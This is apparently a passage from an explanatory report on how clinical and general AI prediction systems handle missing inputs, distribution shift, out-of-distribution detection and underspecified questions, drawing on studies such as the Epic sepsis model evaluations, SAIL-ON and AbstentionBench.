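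Siddappa and colleagues also found that carrying the last value forward did best at predicting sepsis, with an AUROC of 0.787. A model that accepts missing values scored 0.744, and filling in the mean scored 0.733. Seven more elaborate methods, most of them neural networks, scored between 0.722 and 0.732. Three of these networks are designed to use a patient's whole history, but the researchers ran them one hour at a time, so their scores are weak evidence of how well they can perform. The study left out missingness indicators. *Comparing methods for handling missing data in electronic health records* (2025), on bloodstream infections from catheters, found that indicators generally predicted better than imputation and took the least time to apply.

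Imputation methods with similar AUROCs can still lead to different patients being flagged. Siddappa and colleagues had each version of their model flag the 10% of patients with the highest risk. The list produced by carrying values forward differed from the other methods' lists in about 4 of every 10 patients. The lists from the remaining eight methods differed less, but even when two of these methods had no significant difference in AUROC, 14% to 32% of the patients on one list were absent from the other. Some of this may come from retraining the model for each method, but a patient near the cutoff can still gain or lose an alert because of a technical choice that the operator never sees.

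### What a filled-in value hides

A model that receives a lactate of 1 mmol/L has no input showing whether the value was measured or imputed. If developers fill in missing results with the same constant throughout training, and few real results equal that constant exactly, a flexible model can still learn to associate it with a missing result. A model trained only on complete records cannot learn this and will treat the imputed value as a measurement.

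As with the dog's weight, the operator cannot tell from the final figure of 5% that an assumption was made. Reporting 18.5% is more accurate but does not reveal the gap either, because someone with a complete record might also have a risk of 18.5%. For the patient without a lactate result, the test would move the estimate to either 5% or 50%. *Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival*, a study of patients in hospital with COVID-19, proposes showing doctors the range of risks from multiple imputation along with the average. For the patient without a lactate result, the range would at least show that something important is unknown.

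A model's performance can get worse as more inputs go missing, even though its output looks the same. In 2025, *Machine learning models for predicting hepatocellular carcinoma development* reported on models that predict liver cancer in people with hepatitis B. One caught 83% of cancer cases among patients with complete records, 72% among those with at most one input missing and 63% among those with at most four missing. The figure for complete records is very uncertain, with a confidence interval from 54% to 100%, and patients with incomplete records may differ in other ways.

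Some tools, such as PREDICT v3, which estimates survival with breast cancer, instead give no estimate if a mandatory input is missing. In 2026, *Transfer Learning and Machine Learning for Training Five-Year Survival Prognostic Models* found that this excluded about a quarter of the patients in one dataset. Machine-learning models produced estimates for these patients too, although the best single model performed less well on them. An operator can see when PREDICT gives no estimate, but this happens whenever a mandatory field is blank, even if the missing value would make little difference.

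### When the absence of a test is informative

Doctors order tests for a reason, so the fact that a test was ordered can be evidence about the patient's health. Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, measured how strong this evidence is. They used 272 common laboratory tests to predict which of 669,452 patients seen at two Boston hospitals between July 2005 and July 2006 would be alive three years after that period. Their models also accounted for age, sex and race.

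Merely having a test on record was associated with whether patients survived for 233 of the 272 tests (86%). For 211 of these, patients who had the test were less likely to survive. For the other 22, which included cholesterol tests from routine check-ups, they were more likely to survive.

Agniel and colleagues then compared each test's result with its timing (the hour, the day of the week and the interval since the previous test of the same kind). Of the 174 tests for which either one improved predictions of survival, timing was the better predictor for 118 (68%). Timing is informative because doctors rarely test someone's blood in the middle of the night unless they are already worried. Patients with a normal white blood cell count at 4 am had a three-year survival rate of 85.4%, compared with 93.0% for patients with an abnormally low count at 4 pm and 91.4% for those with a high count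 at that hour.

Lactate was an exception: Agniel and colleagues found that the result of a lactate test predicted survival better than its timing, and that the two together predicted it best. All their models were deliberately simple and used one kind of test at a time, so the study does not show how much timing would add to a full clinical model.

Missingness indicators and models that accept gaps can both use the fact that a value is missing. Catoire and colleagues describe a model that predicts serious brain injury partly from whether the patient takes blood thinners. Someone with such an injury may be unable to say, so the injury is more likely when the answer is blank. But this signal depends on how staff and patients behave, and it can become unreliable if their behavior changes.

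Suppose that doctors order lactate tests for the 200 patients out of 1,000 who worry them, and that 40 of the 200 have sepsis. Of the 800 untested patients, 8 have it. If nothing else in the records separates the two groups, a model learns that an untested patient has a 1% risk. Then the hospital's analyser breaks down and nobody gets a lactate test. The model now reports 1% for everyone, including the 200 patients whose risk is 20%. A new testing policy could cause the same error, as could moving the model to another hospital, even if the patients there were no different.

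The model itself may change how doctors behave. *Imputation and Missing Indicators for Handling Missing Longitudinal Data* warns that doctors may order a test more or less often if they know that ordering it affects the prediction. *Informative missingness in electronic health record systems* suggests that this is more likely with a printed score chart, which lists the predictors, than with software that runs in the background.

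Developers can avoid the problem by estimating E[Y | O = o], which leaves out the pattern of missingness. Catoire and colleagues explain that this estimate is less accurate while the pattern is informative and stable, but that changes in the pattern do not affect it. However, estimating it generally requires stronger assumptions about why the values are missing, so Rubin's cases matter again.

A model that relies on doctors' actions may also add little to what the doctors already suspect. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (Yang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) discusses an early sepsis model from the records company Epic. The model's AUROC was 0.62 for predictions made before patients met the criteria for sepsis. It fell to 0.47, slightly worse than chance, when researchers excluded predictions made after the first sign that doctors were planning treatment. The two figures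 cover different sets of predictions, so the gap between them is not an exact measure of how much the model relied on doctors' actions.

An updated version of the model did much better. Its AUROC was 0.82–0.92 and fell only to 0.80–0.90 when the evaluation stopped at the first order for antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture. The weakness is therefore specific to particular models, and developers can test for it.

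### Flagging gaps that could change the decision

Using the average risk for the lactate patient leads to the same decision as filling in "normal", which is not to treat. But some possible test results would put the risk above the treatment threshold and others below it, so the right decision depends on the missing result. This suggests that a system should flag a missing value when plausible values would lead to different decisions.

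To state it precisely, let r(o, u) be the model's risk estimate if the missing values turned out to be u, and let t be the treatment threshold. The software calculates

q = P(r(o, U) ≥ t | O = o, M = m)

which is the probability that the complete record would lead to treatment. It flags the case if q lies between α and 1 − α, where α is a small tolerance such as 5%. For the lactate patient q is 0.3, so the software raises a flag. If a high result meant a risk of only 15%, q would be 0 and the doctor could decide without the test. A flag does not settle whether ordering the test is worth its cost.

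Jin, Mazhude and colleagues (2026), in *A Personalized Computational Framework for Assessing the Sufficiency of Partially Observed Data*, tested a strict version of this rule. Their software draws 100 sets of plausible values for a patient's missing data, runs the model on each set and checks whether all 100 risk scores fall on the same side of the threshold. Even if each draw has only a 1% chance of reversing the decision, at least one of the 100 will reverse it about 63% of the time.

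The researchers applied the rule to two models. One uses 12 inputs to predict which heart-surgery patients will need a ventilator for more than 24 hours, and the other uses 35 inputs to predict deaths over ten years. They supplied the inputs one at a time, starting with the most informative. Once half were supplied, the rest could not change the decision for 86% of the surgery patients and 91% of the people assessed by the ten-year model. These are best-case figures, because in practice the most informative inputs can also be missing. When the researchers added tests in order of how long they take, the model reached its decision without a heart ultrasound for about 75% of the surgery patients.

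The models were also less accurate for patients who needed more than half the inputs, even when their records were complete. The ventilator model was right for 78% of these patients and 94% of the rest, and the mortality model was right for 54% of these patients and 81% of the rest. The risk scores of patients who needed more inputs tended to lie close to the threshold, where errors are more common. A flag may therefore be a reason for caution even after someone has filled in the missing values.

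### Where the rule fails

If the rule raises no flag, the model would probably have made the same decision with a complete record. Jin and colleagues caution that this decision can still be wrong, because the model makes errors even with complete records.

The rule also depends on realistic probabilities for the missing values. Jin and colleagues checked theirs by hiding recorded values and comparing them with the values the software drew, and the two matched well. But this kind of check covers only recorded values. Suppose the software's 0.3 probability of a high lactate came from patients who had the test. If doctors skip the test mainly when they are confident that the result will be normal, the true probability for an untested patient might be 0.03. The expected risk would then be 6.35%, and at a 5% tolerance the case would not need a flag. The error is more dangerous when the software's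 probability is too low, which can happen when the sickest patients miss a test because staff are busy keeping them alive.

When a record has many blanks, the software has to vary the missing values together, because two results that would not change the decision separately may reverse it together. When most values are missing, as in the records of Siddappa and colleagues, the rule could flag so many patients that operators would start to ignore the flags.

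When a value is missing, its field can still contain a zero, a form's default setting or yesterday's result, which the system will then treat as a measurement. Developers can prevent this by storing a mask, a separate list of which values are real. *Multimodal Artificial Intelligence for the Clinical Assessment of Otitis Media*, a review of AI for diagnosing middle-ear infections, recommends a mask so that a model can distinguish a missing eardrum test from a normal result.

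A mask does not help when the data has no field for a fact. *Machine learning detects hidden treatment response patterns* describes a simulated clinical trial in which several patient characteristics determined who responded to the treatment. When the researchers repeated their analysis as if nobody had collected one of these characteristics, the model's accuracy was about 69%, far below its accuracy with complete information. Investigators in that position would "inevitably be blind to its importance", however sophisticated their methods. The rule would not raise a flag either, because there is no blank to vary. A nurse who sees that a patient has become confused might notice such a gap, but only if they know which facts the model uses.

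## Situations unlike the training data

The fox that a receptionist entered as a 6 kg dog has a complete record, so a search for blank fields won't find the problem, which is that the software was trained on data from pet dogs. A difference like this between the training data and the data in use is called a distribution shift. Whether a system can detect one depends on what has changed.

### Four kinds of shift

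Let x be an input, such as a patient's record, and y the right answer for it.

- Changed inputs (covariate shift): P(x) changes but P(y | x) does not. The clinic starts treating mastiffs, which are heavier than any dog in its old records, but the right dose per kilogram stays the same.
- Changed outcome frequencies (label shift): P(y) changes but P(x | y) does not. An outbreak makes parvovirus more common, and infected dogs have the same symptoms as before.
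- A changed relation between input and outcome (concept shift): P(y | x) changes. New guidelines halve the recommended dose, so the same record now calls for a different answer.
- New categories (semantic shift): the right answer never occurred in training. Software that sorts photographs into dogs, cats and horses receives a photograph of a fox.

Some shifts cannot be detected from any single input. Suppose certain symptoms are four times as likely in a dog with parvovirus as in one without. If 5% of patients have the virus, a dog with these symptoms has a 17% chance of being infected. If an outbreak raises the share to 40%, the chance is 73%. A model trained before the outbreak still outputs 17%, although each dog resembles dogs in the training data. The clinic could notice the change by counting how many patients have these symptoms.

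When guidelines change, even that count stays the same, so somebody has to compare the software's doses with the ones vets now prescribe. Out-of-distribution detectors are suited to changed inputs and new categories because they usually examine one input at a time.

### Unfamiliar inputs and likely errors

An unfamiliar input does not always lead to an error. If the dosing software has learned to multiply weight by 5 mg/kg, it calculates the correct dose of 450 mg for a 90 kg mastiff, even if the heaviest dog in its training data weighed 60 kg. It can also calculate the wrong dose for an ordinary beagle. Chow's rule is based on the probability that the answer is right, and unfamiliarity is only one sign that this probability may be low.

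Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that developers often want a model to cope with a change, such as images from a different hospital, rather than just flag it. The two goals can conflict. In a technique called outlier exposure, developers add unfamiliar images to the training data and train the model to be uncertain about them. When Li and colleagues did this with a small image classifier, it became better at detecting most kinds of new category but lost more than 10% of its accuracy on altered images of familiar categories, which it should still have recognised.

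### How the main detectors score an input

Most detectors reduce an input to one number and flag the input if that number crosses a threshold. The classifier for dogs, cats and horses illustrates five ways of calculating the number.

The simplest is the highest class probability, which Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed as a baseline in 2016. The network's last layer produces a raw score fₖ, called a logit, for each class k. The softmax function converts these scores into class probabilities:

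pₖ = exp(fₖ) / Σⱼ exp(fⱼ)

The detector flags the photograph if the largest pₖ is low. This assumes that the network spreads its probability across the classes when it receives something new. But each probability depends only on how well the photograph fits that class compared with the other classes. A fox looks much more like a dog than like a horse, so "dog" may get nearly all the probability.

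The energy score uses the size of the logits, which softmax discards:

E(x) = −log Σₖ exp(fₖ)

Logits of (12, 8, 7) and (5, 1, 0) both give the first class a probability of 97.6%, but their energies are −12.0 and −5.0. The detector rates the image with the higher energy, −5.0, as more likely to be unfamiliar. This works if training has produced larger logits for familiar images than for unfamiliar ones.

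A third method measures distance in feature space. Just before its last layer, the network represents a photograph as a list of numbers called features. The developer runs the training images through the network, calculates the average feature list μ_c for each class c, and estimates a matrix Σ that describes how widely images spread around these averages. For a new image with features z, the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class is

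d(x) = min_c (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c)

The matrix makes the distance relative to the features' usual spread. If the features are uncorrelated, a deviation of 3 adds 9 to the score for a feature with a standard deviation of 1, but only 0.25 for one with a standard deviation of 6. The method assumes that novel images have unusual features. Li and colleagues trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. The network had not been trained to distinguish dogs from cats, and their features overlapped almost entirely. The AUROC for telling the dogs from the familiar images was 0.537, barely above the 0.5 expected by chance.

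An ensemble consists of several networks that start from different random settings and learn from the same data. Suppose five networks each assign a photograph a 60% probability of showing a dog and 40% of showing a cat. Their predictions match, and each indicates that the photograph is ambiguous. For a second photograph, three networks assign 100% to dog and two assign 100% to cat. The average is again 60% to 40%, but the predictions conflict. The mutual information, the measure of epistemic uncertainty introduced earlier, is 0 bits for the first photograph and 0.97 bits for the second, so the detector flags the second.

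This assumes that the networks agree only where the training data support their answer. Li and colleagues object that with enough familiar data, the networks would learn nearly the same function and agree about unfamiliar images too. The researchers tested a related method, which keeps a range of plausible settings for one network's last layer, and found that it got worse at detecting novelty as the training set grew.

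The fifth method estimates a density p(x), which describes how probable different images are under the training distribution, and flags images with a low density. It needs no class labels. The method can fail badly, although it may seem the most direct approach.

### Why a foreign image can have a higher density

Density models sometimes rate images from another source as more likely than the images they learned from. Jaziri, Rogmann and colleagues (2026) note in *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* that one reason is that the density estimate is sensitive to low-level statistics. A pixel in a smooth area is easy to predict from its neighbours, so a picture with large plain areas can get a high density whatever it shows.

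A high density also does not mean that an input is typical. Suppose each familiar "image" consists of 1,000 numbers drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The density is highest when all the numbers are 0, a uniform grey picture. But the squares of the numbers in a typical draw add up to about 1,000, so practically no draw comes close to all zeros. The grey picture's density is about 10²¹⁷ times that of a typical familiar image, so a density threshold would never flag it.

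A more accurate density model can be worse at detecting novel data. In an example from Li and colleagues, familiar data follow a normal distribution with mean 0, novel data follow one with mean 2, and both have a standard deviation of 1. A perfect model of the familiar data gives −2 and 2 the same novelty score, although −2 is almost certainly familiar. Its AUROC is 0.855. A model that wrongly places the familiar data far to the left gives larger values higher novelty scores and reaches 0.921, the best possible. The ideal score depends on the ratio p(x | novel) / p(x), and familiar data can be used to estimate only the denominator.

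### What comparisons in 2025 and 2026 found

These five methods were all in use by 2020, and researchers have proposed many refinements since. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, compared 22 scores on image classifiers. They measured separately how well each score detected novel images and classification errors on familiar ones. No score was best in every case, as the table shows.

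| Task | Best on a convolutional network | Best on a fine-tuned vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting errors on familiar images | Class-probability scores | Class-probability scores |
| Detecting novel images that resemble the training set | Energy and the highest logit | No consistent winner |
| Detecting moderately different images | Energy and scores based on feature geometry | Error in reconstructing the features |
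| Detecting very different images | Scores based on feature geometry | Mixed, including scores based on what a reconstruction leaves out |

The plain Mahalanobis distance rarely reached the top group on these small image collections. A version that first normalises the features won most often on ImageNet, a much larger collection. The comparison left out ensembles and density models. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier also tried to use the geometry of a new network's features to predict which scores would suit it. This worked well between two closely related convolutional networks, but on ImageNet models and fine-tuned transformers it did about as well as a random shortlist of the same size.

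Even detectors with competitive results can miss most novel images. Li and colleagues tested 14 classifiers trained on ImageNet and set the detector's threshold to accept 95% of familiar images. When the detector used class probabilities, energy or similar scores, it also accepted more than 60% of novel images on average.

Some poor results come from faulty tests. Balachandran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, investigated a detector with an AUROC of 0.326 on scanned documents, well below chance. The test treated memos as novel, although both the classifier's training data and the detector's reference set of familiar documents contained memos. After Balachandran removed the memos and retrained the classifier, the AUROC rose to 0.911. Other researchers had already found that more than half of the pictures in some "novel" test sets for ImageNet show objects from ImageNet's own categories.

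Balachandran then checked 24 standard test pairs for the same mistake. The check flagged only one, which was probably just a difficult pair. The corrected detector was still no real improvement on the Mahalanobis distance.

### The proof that no detector can work for every kind of novelty

Fang and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, asked whether better algorithms could solve the problem in general. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, set out the question as follows. An algorithm sees examples from a familiar distribution only. In use, a share α of the inputs comes from an unknown distribution, and the error rate of a detector h is

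R(h) = (1 − α) · R_in(h) + α · R_out(h)

R_in is the share of familiar inputs that the detector wrongly flags as novel, and R_out is the share of novel inputs that it misses. Detection is learnable if an algorithm, given enough examples, almost always gets close to the lowest possible error rate for any pair of familiar and novel input distributions. Fang and colleagues proved that no algorithm can do this unless the pairs are restricted.

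If a fox's record is identical to that of a real 6 kg dog, no detector can tell them apart. Detection can fail even if familiar and novel inputs never overlap in this way. Suppose a detector is trained on blood-test values from 1,000 dogs and then receives 4.37, which is not among them. Dogs may be able to have this value, or it may lie in a narrow interval where only foxes have values. The 1,000 values fit both possibilities, so the detector gives the same answer in either case and is wrong in one of them. More examples make the possible gaps narrower, but some always remain.

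Garov and Chaudhuri strengthened this result by showing that ruling out overlap is not enough even if the algorithm can collect as many examples as each case requires. This disproved a conjecture by Fang and colleagues. But Garov and Chaudhuri also proved that detection becomes learnable under assumptions that are often plausible.

The simplest assumption is that every novel input lies more than some known distance τ from every possible familiar one. The detector can then accept any input within τ of a training example and flag everything else. It never accepts a novel input, and its false alarms become rarer as the examples cover more of the familiar region. If that region has a known maximum size, the developer can calculate in advance how many examples are enough. Another sufficient assumption is that the distributions of familiar and novel inputs do not overlap and that the density of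 at least one changes smoothly.

Collecting enough examples can still be impractical. If a developer divides the range of each measurement into ten intervals, three measurements give 1,000 combinations and 20 give 10²⁰. This may be why practical detectors use a network's learned features instead of raw pixels, although those features aren't guaranteed to separate familiar inputs from novel ones either.

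In their extended paper, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), Fang and colleagues note that some conditions behind their impossibility theorems may not hold in practice. The theorems therefore do not imply that a given detector will fail on foxes. But a developer who promises to detect anything unfamiliar is assuming something about the unknown inputs, and tests on known examples can only partly support that assumption.

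### Whether standard detectors answer the wrong question

Li and colleagues object instead that detectors do not measure what an operator wants to know, which is whether an input comes from a new source. Feature-based detectors measure whether the network's representation of an input is unusual, and probability-based ones measure whether the network's predicted probabilities are spread across the familiar labels. A classifier trained on cats and dogs may label an aeroplane as one of them with high confidence if the aeroplane has a feature that distinguishes cats from dogs.

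A classifier can also mistake familiar images for novel ones. Many ImageNet photographs show objects from several categories, so the classifier is rightly unsure which label to choose. When Li and colleagues used probability-based scores to distinguish such photographs from novel ones, the AUROC was only about 0.6, where 0.5 is chance.

To find out how much information the features contain, the researchers trained a simple classifier on both familiar and novel images, although a real detector would not have the novel ones to train on. Even with features from a very large vision model, the classifier's AUROC was below 0.95 on novel images that resembled ImageNet. Using only the most relevant features raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis method by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the best features for one set of novel images could make detection worse on another, so a developer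 cannot choose them without knowing which novel images the system will encounter.

Adding an "anything else" class has the same weakness. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of everything else. It correctly rejected bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but did poorly on hamsters and mice.

Balachandran's results support much of this critique. In 19 correctly constructed tests, a classifier trained on labelled novel examples separated novel from familiar inputs with an AUROC of 0.87 to 1.00. Detectors without such examples performed worse. The information needed to separate the inputs was usually present, but the detectors did not isolate the relevant part.

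Jaziri and colleagues replace the single score with many measurements. They prove that for almost any single score, different distributions can produce exactly the same scores. Their method uses a diffusion model, which learns to remove noise from images, and records how its reconstruction differs from the input at several noise levels. It matched or beat leading detectors and could also identify the type of shift. Knowing the type is useful because a blurred photograph can be retaken, but a new species requires more training.

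The critique matters less if the operator mainly wants to know whether an answer is wrong. Uncertainty about the label is relevant to that question, which may explain why class probabilities did best at detecting ordinary errors. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier cite a comparison in medical imaging in which no other score beat the highest class probability across all sources of failure. However, this score cannot reveal the errors that a network makes with high confidence.

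### Why most alarms are false when novelty is rare

Suppose a detector catches 95% of novel inputs and wrongly flags 5% of ordinary ones. If the scores of both groups follow normal distributions with equal spread, its AUROC is 0.99. Now suppose that 1 input in 1,000 is novel. Among 100,000 inputs, the detector flags 95 of the 100 novel ones and 4,995 of the 99,900 ordinary ones. The share of alarms that are correct is

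95 / (95 + 4,995) ≈ 1.9%

The AUROC does not depend on how common novel inputs are, so it does not reflect this. The table shows the same detector at three frequencies of novel inputs.

| Share of inputs that are novel | Correct alarms per 100,000 inputs | False alarms per 100,000 inputs | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 9,500 | 4,500 | 67.9% |
| 1 in 100 | 950 | 4,950 | 16.1% |
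| 1 in 1,000 | 95 | 4,995 | 1.9% |

If 1 in 1,000 inputs were novel and the detector caught 95% of them, it would have to flag fewer than 1 in 1,000 ordinary inputs for half of its alarms to be correct.

An alarm that is usually false can still be worth having. It raises the probability that an input is novel from 0.1% to 1.9%, and an input that passes has only about a 1 in 19,000 chance of being novel. The operator has to check about 54 alarms for each novel input found. That takes less than an hour if each check takes a minute, but 27 hours if each alarm calls a vet away for half an hour.

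A lasting change is much easier to detect than a single odd case. Among 20 ordinary patients, this detector would raise one false alarm on average, and it would raise five or more only about 0.3% of the time. If the clinic switched to treating foxes, the detector would flag about 19 of the next 20 patients. Counting recent alarms can therefore reveal the switch within a day, although it would miss a single fox among thousands of dogs.

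### The Epic sepsis model

Epic released the first version of its sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Epic had reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83 from three sites. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospitalisations of 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan. Sepsis occurred in 7% of the hospitalisations, and the AUROC was 0.63. Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that the model missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis and frequently raised false alarms. Epic disputed the study.

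Much of the disagreement was about what counted as sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers accepted that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but considered its definition of sepsis, based on billing codes alone, imprecise and of little clinical use. So moving the model to a new hospital does not explain the whole gap between 0.63 and Epic's figures.

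Results also varied widely between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports AUROCs from 0.47 to 0.83 in individual validations. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combined three studies with 922,754 cases in total and found an AUROC of 0.65.

An out-of-distribution detector would probably not have revealed the problem, because the patients in Michigan were ordinary hospital patients whose records may not have looked unusual. If the outcome is defined differently or doctors treat patients differently, the relation between record and outcome changes, but the inputs can look the same. Researchers found the weakness by comparing predictions with what happened to the patients.

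Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in November 2022. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* describes it as a set of decision trees that learns from each hospital's own records and uses a clinical definition of sepsis. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 patient encounters in four US health systems. The second version's AUROC was between 0.82 and 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first version on the same patients.

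Because few patients have sepsis, the model still produces many false alarms. When Wong, Currey and colleagues set the alert threshold to catch 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. In Michigan, for example, 4.1% of patients had sepsis and the model wrongly flagged 17% of the others, so about 13% of flagged patients had it. To catch one case in the 12 hours before it began, staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts.

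The threshold for catching 60% of cases was a score of 14 in Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia. A hospital that copied another's threshold could therefore miss far more cases than it expected. Wong, Currey and colleagues recommend that each hospital test the model on its own patients.

The second version also comes with a simple form of abstention. On Epic's advice, the researchers discarded scores from a patient's first hour if no blood count was available, because such scores had varied too much in Epic's tests. As a result, 10% to 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the health system, had no usable score before sepsis began. According to Epic, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version by August 2025, and more than 100 organisations still used the first.

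### Open-world AI and the SAIL-ON programme

Some systems must keep working after a sudden change, with no time for developers to retrain them. Research on open-world AI studies agents that must detect such a change, characterise it and adapt after little experience of it. *Open-World Learning for Radically Autonomous Agents* (Langley, 2019) gives the example of an underwater vehicle built for coastal waters that enters an unfamiliar region, where currents push it off course and kelp can foul its propellers.

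Langley divides such an agent into four parts. A performance part steers the vehicle, and a monitoring part compares what happens with what the agent's model predicted. If the vehicle veers to the right, a diagnostic part evaluates possible causes, such as a cross-current or a bent propeller. A repair part then changes the relevant piece of the model, for instance by making the steering allow for currents. An image classifier cannot check its predictions in this way until someone gives it the correct label.

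DARPA's SAIL-ON programme, whose aims the first section described, ran from 2019 to 2023. *Introduction to open-world AI* (Holder, Langley and colleagues, 2025) describes the programme. Ten teams built agents, and six other teams designed the tests and kept the novelties secret from them. The secrecy mattered because researchers who test their own systems know which surprises are coming. The test environments included Monopoly, Minecraft, Angry Birds and image recognition. The programme sorted novelties into eight types, which Holder and colleagues illustrate with chess. For example, a wider board is a new object, and a rule that captured pieces return after a delay is a new kind of event.

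Each trial began with ordinary games. The testers then introduced a novelty at a point unknown to the agent and kept it in place. A detection counted as correct only if the agent first reported novelty after this point. An agent that reacted to every odd game would do badly. If it wrongly flagged 5% of ordinary games, it would get through 50 of them without a false alarm only 8% of the time. The agent therefore had to gather evidence over several games, which delayed detection.

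Two further measures compared the agent with a baseline, a strong conventional agent that had no means of adapting. If P is performance, such as the share of games won, they are

reaction = P(agent, after) / P(baseline, before)

improvement = P(agent, after) / [P(agent, after) + P(baseline, after)]

Suppose the baseline wins 80% of its games before the change and 30% after it, while the adaptive agent wins 60% after it. The reaction score is 0.75, because the agent's win rate is three-quarters of the baseline's original rate. The improvement score is 0.67, where 0.5 would mean the agent did no better than the baseline after the change.

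By the end of the programme, each agent had to handle all eight types of novelty in three environments and a military one. Holder and colleagues, who include the programme's manager, report lessons from the evaluations but no overall scores. They report that performance after a change did not depend directly on detecting the change accurately, because some agents used methods that it did not affect. For instance, an agent that plans each chess move from the current rules may need no special response to a wider board. This lesson counts against a strong version of the claim that a system must notice novelty to be useful.

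Characterising a novelty also did little to help agents adapt to it. A description might still help an operator decide whether to intervene, but these measures did not cover that. Agents that could act had an advantage over those that only classified images, because they could try something and observe the result, while an image classifier had to request correct labels.

In tests based on a version of Angry Birds, people remained better than the agents at physics puzzles with novel rules. The programme ended in 2023, and Holder and colleagues list language models as a direction for future work, so these results provide little evidence about agents built on recent models.

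## Questions that leave out what the answer needs

A question can be about a familiar subject, in familiar words, and still have no single answer. For example, the dog owner asked for a prednisone dose without giving the dog's weight, which the dose depends on. An out-of-distribution detector would probably accept that message, because owners often ask about doses. The language model itself therefore has to detect that the weight is missing.

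### What makes a question answerable

Gu, Li and colleagues (2026) formally define when a question is answerable in *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*. Let q be a question, c its context and F(c, q) the set of answers that the two together support. The question is answerable if F(c, q) contains exactly one answer, and underspecified otherwise.

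In one example, Jenny gives a third of a pizza to Bill and a quarter to Mark, then eats two slices. How many slices are left? If the pizza had 12 slices, the answer is 3, and if it had 24, the answer is 8. The question has no single answer until someone specifies how many slices the pizza had.

A question can fail this test in several ways. The table shows four of the six categories that Kirichenko and colleagues use in AbstentionBench. The example about Annie comes from *Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026). Different actresses played Annie in the 1982, 1999 and 2014 versions.

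| Problem | Example | Supported answers | What would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing context | How many slices of Jenny's pizza are left? | One for each possible pizza | The number of slices |
| Unclear intent | Who played Annie? | One for each version | Knowing which version the user means |
| False premise | When did Marie Curie win her third Nobel Prize? | None, because she won two | Correcting the user |
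| Unknown answer | What was the first word anyone ever spoke? | No particular one | Nothing the user could add |

The other two categories are matters of opinion and questions whose answers may have changed since the model was trained. A question can belong to more than one category.

### Questions with a sensible default

Taken literally, the definition makes many ordinary questions unanswerable. Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, give the example "Who is the prime minister?", which people may answer by naming the one in their own country. Su and Cardie drew 1,000 questions from a dataset of real queries. Annotators had marked 575 of them as ambiguous, with an average of 4.3 interpretations each. An assistant that asked for clarification of every ambiguous question would interrupt its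 users on more than half of these questions.

One fix is to treat the user's location and today's date as part of the context. These facts usually make one interpretation likely, but they don't rule out the others. For example, someone in Britain may be writing a quiz about Canada. Chow's rule works better here than counting possible answers, because it accounts for both the chance of being right and the harm an error would do. If 95% of users mean their own country's prime minister and the model can correctly name that person, it should answer unless a wrong answer does more than 19 times as much harm as a right answer does good.

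For the prednisone question, suppose that 10% of dogs weigh close enough to 20 kg for a 100 mg dose to be acceptable. Assuming that the dog weighs 20 kg is then worthwhile only if the harm from a wrong answer is less than a ninth of the benefit from a right one, which is clearly false for a drug dose.

The definition also excludes requests that have many acceptable answers, such as "name a prime number". A question meets the definition only if the user would reject some of the answers it supports.

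Conditional replies are also hard to score, because the same helpful reply could pass one test and fail another. For example, "Give 5 mg for each kilogram she weighs" is right for every dog with that prescription. Kirichenko and colleagues define abstention broadly enough to include partial answers and replies that point out what is missing, but Gu and colleagues instructed the automatic judge they used in training to treat a formula with variables as a failure to abstain.

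Even the answer options can change whether a question is answerable. *Abstain-QA*, a multiple-choice test, includes "I don't know" as an option. *Abstain-R1* (2026) reuses the test without that option, on the grounds that including it makes every question formally answerable.

### AbstentionBench

Kirichenko and colleagues reviewed 82 existing datasets and assembled a benchmark of 20 datasets, with over 35,000 unanswerable questions as well as answerable ones. For three collections of maths and science problems, they made the unanswerable versions. They copied problems that give information before the final question and deleted everything before that question. The pizza problem, for example, would become "How many slices are left?"

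They tested 20 models, including GPT-4o, o1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Their main measure was recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstained. Recall ranged from nearly perfect on a set of questions with unknown answers to nearly zero on a set of medical questions.

Larger models were hardly better at abstaining. Llama models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters had about the same average recall. More accurate models were not reliably better either. They abstained better on the shortened school maths problems, but on questions about changing facts, they were worse at abstaining when their knowledge might be out of date.

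Two of the models had received extra training in step-by-step reasoning, so the researchers could compare each with the model it was built from. Recall was 24% lower on average after the training, and it fell even on maths and science, which such training targets. When the researchers let one of these models reason for longer, its accuracy rose, but its recall stayed level or fell. The same experiment on o1 gave mixed results.

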